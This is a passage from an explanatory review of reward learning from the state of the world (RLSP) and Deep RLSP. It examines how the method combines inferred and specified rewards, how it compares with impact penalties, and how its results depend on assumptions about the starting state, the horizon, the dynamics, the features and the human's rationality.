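The sum includes Alice's own errand, which the robot should not pursue. If she was on her way to the black door, the inferred reward may favour that door, which would conflict with the robot's task of reaching the purple one. Shah and colleagues propose dividing θ_Alice into a task part ("go to the black door") and a frame part ("don't break vases"), so that the robot can add only the frame part to its instructions. One observed state is not enough to separate the two parts. They suggest, but did not test, using several people, or one person whose tasks change over time, and treating what stays constant as the frame.

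Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) addressed the problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They object to adding the rewards mainly because this produces a single reward with no uncertainty, even when the two sources contradict each other. Adding the rewards can also override a point on which the sources agree. In one small example, following either reward alone leads to a state where a third feature is present, but following their sum leads to a state where it is absent.

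Multitask Inverse Reward Design, an alternative to adding two rewards together, simulates behaviour under each reward, mixes the results in varying proportions and runs inverse reinforcement learning on each mixture. This gives a range of rewards for behaviour in between. The test was a gridworld kitchen where dough can become either cake or avocado toast. One reward favoured toast with a weight of 1, and the other favoured cake with a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The sensible course was to make dough and stop, since either dish might be the right one. When the rewards were added, the robot always made toast. With the new method, the stronger reward dominated less often, but the robot sometimes did nothing.

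Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote both of those rewards by hand. They also ran a test with a reward inferred by RLSP, but in that test the inferred and specified rewards agreed. The kitchen already contained a cake, and RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cakes, while the specified reward gave them a weight of 1. With six of the seven methods compared, including addition, the robot made another cake. The seventh method treated both rewards as noisy measurements of the true one. It put the weight for cakes at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cakes are bad, and the robot didn't bake. The test shows that the methods can handle RLSP's output, but not how they would settle a conflict between the reward Alice specified and the one inferred from the state of her house.

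### Impact penalties and catastrophe

Relative reachability is an impact penalty, also called an impact measure, and the comparison with it might suggest that RLSP could replace such penalties. One reader objected that impact penalties are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe. RLSP does not aim to do that, so another part of the AI system would have to.

Shah agreed, and said that RLSP was never meant as a drop-in replacement. Its weaker goal is to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without taking more of their time. When asked what would prevent a catastrophe, Shah suggested that RLSP might be one component of an AI system that follows human norms, but said this was not a worked-out plan for AI safety. Shah also advised against having a powerful system simply maximize the inferred reward.

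Shah's objection to impact penalties is that there may be no weight that works. A penalty small enough to let the robot do useful things may be too small to prevent a disaster, and some intermediate weights may both block useful actions and allow disasters. The easy battery test shows the first problem on a small scale, since the penalties passed only when their weight was small. RLSP can distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, but only by learning about a particular person's values. An impact penalty is supposed to work whatever those values are, which is most useful when nobody has had a chance to shape the environment or when the inference is wrong.

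Krakovna and colleagues had published their own test environments, including the sushi belt, but Shah and colleagues did not run RLSP on them. Shah's reason was that no person has been acting in those environments, so the observed state reflects nobody's wishes and RLSP would very likely fail. Shah expected that a version with good features and a large enough model of the world could solve most of the same problems in a more realistic setting. The reason for leaving out those environments is sound, since RLSP infers preferences from the effects of people's past actions. But the omission means that the two methods were compared only in environments built for RLSP.

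## What the inference assumes and what happens when it is wrong

In the tests described so far, the robot knew where Alice had started, how long she had been acting (the horizon) and how the room worked. The designers had also given it a short list of features that included the ones she cared about. A robot entering a real house would have to guess much of this. Shah and colleagues reran their gridworlds with an unknown starting state and with the wrong horizon. Objections to the other assumptions rest mostly on counterexamples.

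### An unknown starting state

In the first rerun, Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with a uniform prior, under which Alice was equally likely to have started in any state of the gridworld. Most of the inferred weights shrank. The penalty for broken vases fell because Alice never went near the vase in many of the pasts that were now possible. The positive weight on apples in the basket fell because the basket might already have held one or two when she started, in which case she had picked fewer and presumably wanted them less. The penalty for breaking the toy train grew slightly, perhaps because Alice might have started closer to the train and had more chances to step on it.

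The robot still behaved well in all these rooms. RLSP's mistaken weight for carpets fell to about zero because routes from other starting points often don't cross them.

The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase, so it passed the one test that RLSP had failed. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through that vase, so finding it intact is now some evidence that she cares about it.

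In the earlier vase example, uncertainty about whether the vase was in Alice's way weakens the robot's inference if it was, and makes an inference possible if it wasn't. With the vase in her way, Alice goes around it 27% of the time if she is indifferent and 88% of the time if she minds breaking it. Suppose the robot initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, then finds the vase intact. The probability that she minds rises to 77% if the robot knows the vase was in her way, but stays at 50% if it knows the vase was nowhere near her route. If it considers both routes equally likely, the probability rises to 60%.

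Shah and colleagues describe this as a protection against overfitting to the few pasts that fit a known start. But a robot that found out where Alice had started would lose that protection and go back to walking through the far-away vase. Their conclusion that designers needn't be particularly careful with this prior is also based on only five small environments.

### The wrong horizon

In the second rerun, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP different values of the horizon T, kept the robot's own time fixed and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They used the uniform prior again, because with a known start a wrong T often makes the observed state impossible to reach. If Alice's door is six steps from where she began, she could not have reached it in two steps.

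The robot did worse when the assumed T was too small. One or two actions could serve many goals, so they reveal little about what Alice wants. In the three-weight vase calculation, cutting T from 3 to 1 lowered the probability that she wants the vase intact from 80% to 49%.

Setting T too high did not harm inferences about what to avoid, because an intact vase is stronger evidence the longer it is assumed to have survived. But it did harm inferences about what to do. Someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps, when she could have collected many more, can't want apples very much, so the robot placed little value on picking them.

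The battery environment caused a different problem. The train's state shows that it received its battery two steps before the robot arrived. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she would have had to wait until the 98th to insert it, even though the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. No reward explains that behaviour well, and the robot's performance fell.

Shah and colleagues conclude that when T is wrong, performance falls back gracefully to what the specified reward would have achieved alone, so RLSP "does not hurt". That may be true of these gridworlds, but a wrong inference could do little harm in them. In the apples environment the specified reward is zero, so it contains no useful instructions that a wrong inference could undermine. The other environments had few features, all chosen by hand, which limited the ways an inference could go wrong.

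RLSP could hurt if the robot underestimates how long a person has been acting. Suppose Alice has taken all her books off the shelves to paint the wall, but the robot assumes she has been acting for only ten minutes. In most of the pasts it considers, the books were already on the floor and she left them there. It may infer that she likes them there, and then tidy less well than a robot that followed only her instructions.

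Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make long plans with many parts, and that a robot considering only a fragment of a plan may infer a bad reward, especially if it also knows little about the starting state. They write that the robustness they found may be specific to their gridworlds, and that they don't know how serious the problem would be elsewhere.

### An Alice who stops when the robot arrives

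Even with the right T, RLSP models Alice as if her time in the room ended when the robot arrived. It calculates her values backwards from zero at that point, so nothing that happens afterwards can influence her actions in the model.

Shah gives the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. RLSP's model leaves out everything that happens after the robot arrives, so it can't explain the boxes as preparation for the move. The robot may conclude that Alice likes having boxes in her living room.

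The same assumption explains why the modelled Alice became less careful with the vase towards the end of the worked example. If the vase broke just before the robot arrived, the real Alice would still have to live without it afterwards.

Shah has written that there was no good reason for this choice. The team had copied it from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where it is more reasonable because the data are demonstrations. They noticed the mistake only when the work was nearly done, and the results were good enough that they didn't redo everything, which would have taken a lot of work.

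Shah's dissertation still assumes that the robot sees the final state of Alice's behaviour. On the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Shah mentioned the alternative of treating the observed state as a random moment from an infinitely long past. Alice would then plan without an end date and could be packing for a move, so the robot could explain the boxes correctly, but only if its model of the world included moving house.

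### Dynamics and features

A robot can also go wrong because it misunderstands how the room works. If it doesn't know that dust settles on its own, every past it simulates for a dusty vase has to include someone making the vase dusty, so the robot infers that Alice wants her vase dusty.

A robot with no knowledge of dynamics could still look for patterns and preserve them. If it saw many intact vases and no broken ones, it might try to keep the vases intact. But Shah points out that most cliffs have no warning signs near them, so the same robot might stop people from putting signs up.

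Shah is not very worried about the need for known dynamics. How vases break is a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's values, so a capable AI system should learn it along with everything else. This is a good answer to the dusty vase, but it is less reassuring about small errors. Shah has also written that slight mistakes in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions will lead to big mistakes in the inferred reward. Shah guessed that inverse reinforcement learning from large amounts of recorded behaviour would be less fragile.

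Errors can also accumulate when an algorithm reasons over many steps. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies this problem in a related setting, where a system learns a reward from people's preferences but cannot see the full state. The system estimates the hidden part with a learned model, whose errors can accumulate. RLSP normally assumes that the robot sees the whole state, so it would face the same difficulty in a house where closed cupboards hide part of the state.

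The features also limit which rewards the robot can infer. If the reward could be any function of the state, the best explanation of what the robot sees would usually be a reward of 1 for exactly the observed state and 0 for every other. That reward is useless because it treats a broken vase and a chair moved by an inch as equally bad. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with demonstrations, and RLSP has less data to overcome it. A short list of features rules out such rewards because the robot can only choose weights for vases, carpets and doors.

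It is less clear that a capable system would learn suitable features on its own. Shah was unsure whether features are more like facts or more like values. An AI system might arrive at ways of dividing up the world that seem natural to us, but they may seem natural only because people already use them. If features are partly values, a designer who writes the list of features has already told the robot some of what Alice cares about.

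### What RLSP assumes about Alice

RLSP attributes everything in the room to one person with fixed preferences. If Alice opens the window every morning and her flatmate closes it every evening, the state of the window depends on when the robot arrives. Shah lists this as a limitation, along with the fact that people's values change and that other people can manipulate those values.

The one person is also assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, which makes serious mistakes rare. In an interview on TalkRL, Shah was asked what a robot would infer from world hunger under this assumption. He answered that it would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food and conclude that people care about eating. It might also conclude that Western countries care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah said that we may not want a robot to learn this, but that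 it is in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do. Another possible explanation is that many people do care but fail to organise themselves. RLSP can't infer this because its model includes only one person and no failures of organisation.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how errors in the model of the person affect reward inference in general. In the worst case, a small error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily bad. On average, and under some further assumptions, the error in the reward should be small. This average result is less reassuring for RLSP, which observes only one state and has no other observations to correct it if it is misleading.

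People also have to learn how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still improving. They first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that her average loss compared with the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero. The observer can then work out which action she prefers, but in general nothing more. Their proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. She would do this if only that action had any value, but she might also do it if all actions were equally good, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart.

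If the learner is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates approach the truth, an observer can recover her full preferences by counting how often she takes each action, with an average error that shrinks over time. This works because she sometimes chooses worse options, and how often she chooses them shows how much worse she thinks they are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not test RLSP, and their observer sees every action. RLSP has only the final state, where an early mistake can look like a later choice. Suppose Alice breaks the vase in her first week because she hasn't yet learned how narrow the hallway is. Even if she has been careful ever since, the vase is still broken, and in the three-weight calculation a broken vase lowers the probability that she wanted it whole from 33% to 20%.

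Alice may also be wrong about how her environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people on a gridworld navigation task. They gave participants an understanding of how the gridworld worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. Participants' beliefs about the dynamics influenced their feedback, whether they compared pairs of behaviours, corrected the agent's route or switched the agent off. A system that assumes people understand the dynamics can mistake a misconception for a preference.

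The trial used deliberate feedback and did not involve RLSP, but RLSP makes the same assumption. It uses the same dynamics P to work out what Alice expects her actions to do and what they actually did. If she brushes past a vase she thinks is made of rubber and it breaks, RLSP treats the breakage as a risk she knowingly took. A designer could use a separate set of beliefs for Alice's planning, but the robot would then have to infer those beliefs too, and it can't determine from one broken vase whether she misjudged the vase or didn't care about it.

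### Preferences that people did not act on

RLSP can miss preferences for things that people want but did not arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. People need it, but it is there in spite of what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Shah adds that the algorithm might even infer a preference for more carbon dioxide, since human activity has been producing it. The error arises because evolution adapted people to the atmosphere, while RLSP only accounts for people adapting their surroundings to themselves.

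Shah and colleagues consider this a minor issue for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems. As with the far-away vase, there is no human effort from which RLSP can infer the value of the thing at risk.

### Deep RLSP

In 2021, Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan tried to avoid hand-picking features and enumerating all possible pasts. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, uses neural networks to sample likely pasts instead.

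Simulating the past means running the usual prediction in reverse. One network, the inverse policy, takes a state and predicts which action led to it. Another, the inverse dynamics model, takes the state and that action and predicts the state before. Alternating between the two produces a possible past, one step at a time. Deep RLSP then simulates forwards with the policy that is best for its current reward, and compares the features of the two sets of simulations:

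change in θ ∝ average features going backwards − average features going forwards

The algorithm raises the weight of features that are more common in the simulated pasts than in the forward simulations, and lowers the weight of those that are less common. It then retrains the policy on the new reward and repeats the process. The weights stop changing when the two sets of simulations match.

The features come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each state into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the state from them. Lindner and Shah trained this network and the inverse dynamics model on a robot's random movements, so neither needed human data. The inverse policy has to learn from the current policy's behaviour, because a state's likely past can depend on the policy.

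Lindner and Shah also reran the 2019 gridworlds, but with the original hand-coded features, so they did not test whether learned features would work there. The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to train simulated robots to walk. Lindner and Shah trained a policy to run or hop, then used Deep RLSP to try to recover the behaviour from a single state. Both a cheetah-like robot and a one-legged hopper learned to move forward, though not as well as robots trained on the true reward. A MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions, which makes the task easier because a single state already shows which way the robot is moving.

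A much simpler method could exploit this by rewarding the robot for being in states whose learned features resemble those of the observed state, without simulating any past. When the target behaviour was a cheetah running backwards and the algorithm saw one state, this method earned an average return of 12,443, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP. Simulating the past can evidently work less well than matching the observed state when the robot should keep doing what it was doing in that state.

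Copying the snapshot failed on another skill, balancing the cheetah on its front leg. Deep RLSP roughly learned this skill from a single state, although the cheetah wasn't especially good at balancing and its head sometimes touched the ground. Nobody had a reward function for balancing, so Lindner and Shah judged the results by watching videos. Balancing is the better example of what the method is for, but videos are weaker evidence than a measured return.

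Deep RLSP only partly relaxed the assumptions about dynamics, because it learned to predict backwards but still relied on a simulator to predict forwards. Each backward prediction also starts from the previous one, so errors can build up. The simulated pasts covered only about ten steps, which is enough for part of a cheetah's stride but too short for a task like packing up a house. Lindner and Shah thought their simple way of learning the models was unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots, but hoped that progress in model-based reinforcement learning would help.

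The experiments did not test the assumptions about Alice. The "human" was a trained policy with the same body as the robot, so the robot could directly use the policy that Deep RLSP had inferred. A household robot would have to turn what it learned about Alice into behaviour for a different body. Lindner and Shah also focused on imitating skills and left safety constraints, such as not breaking the vase, for later work.
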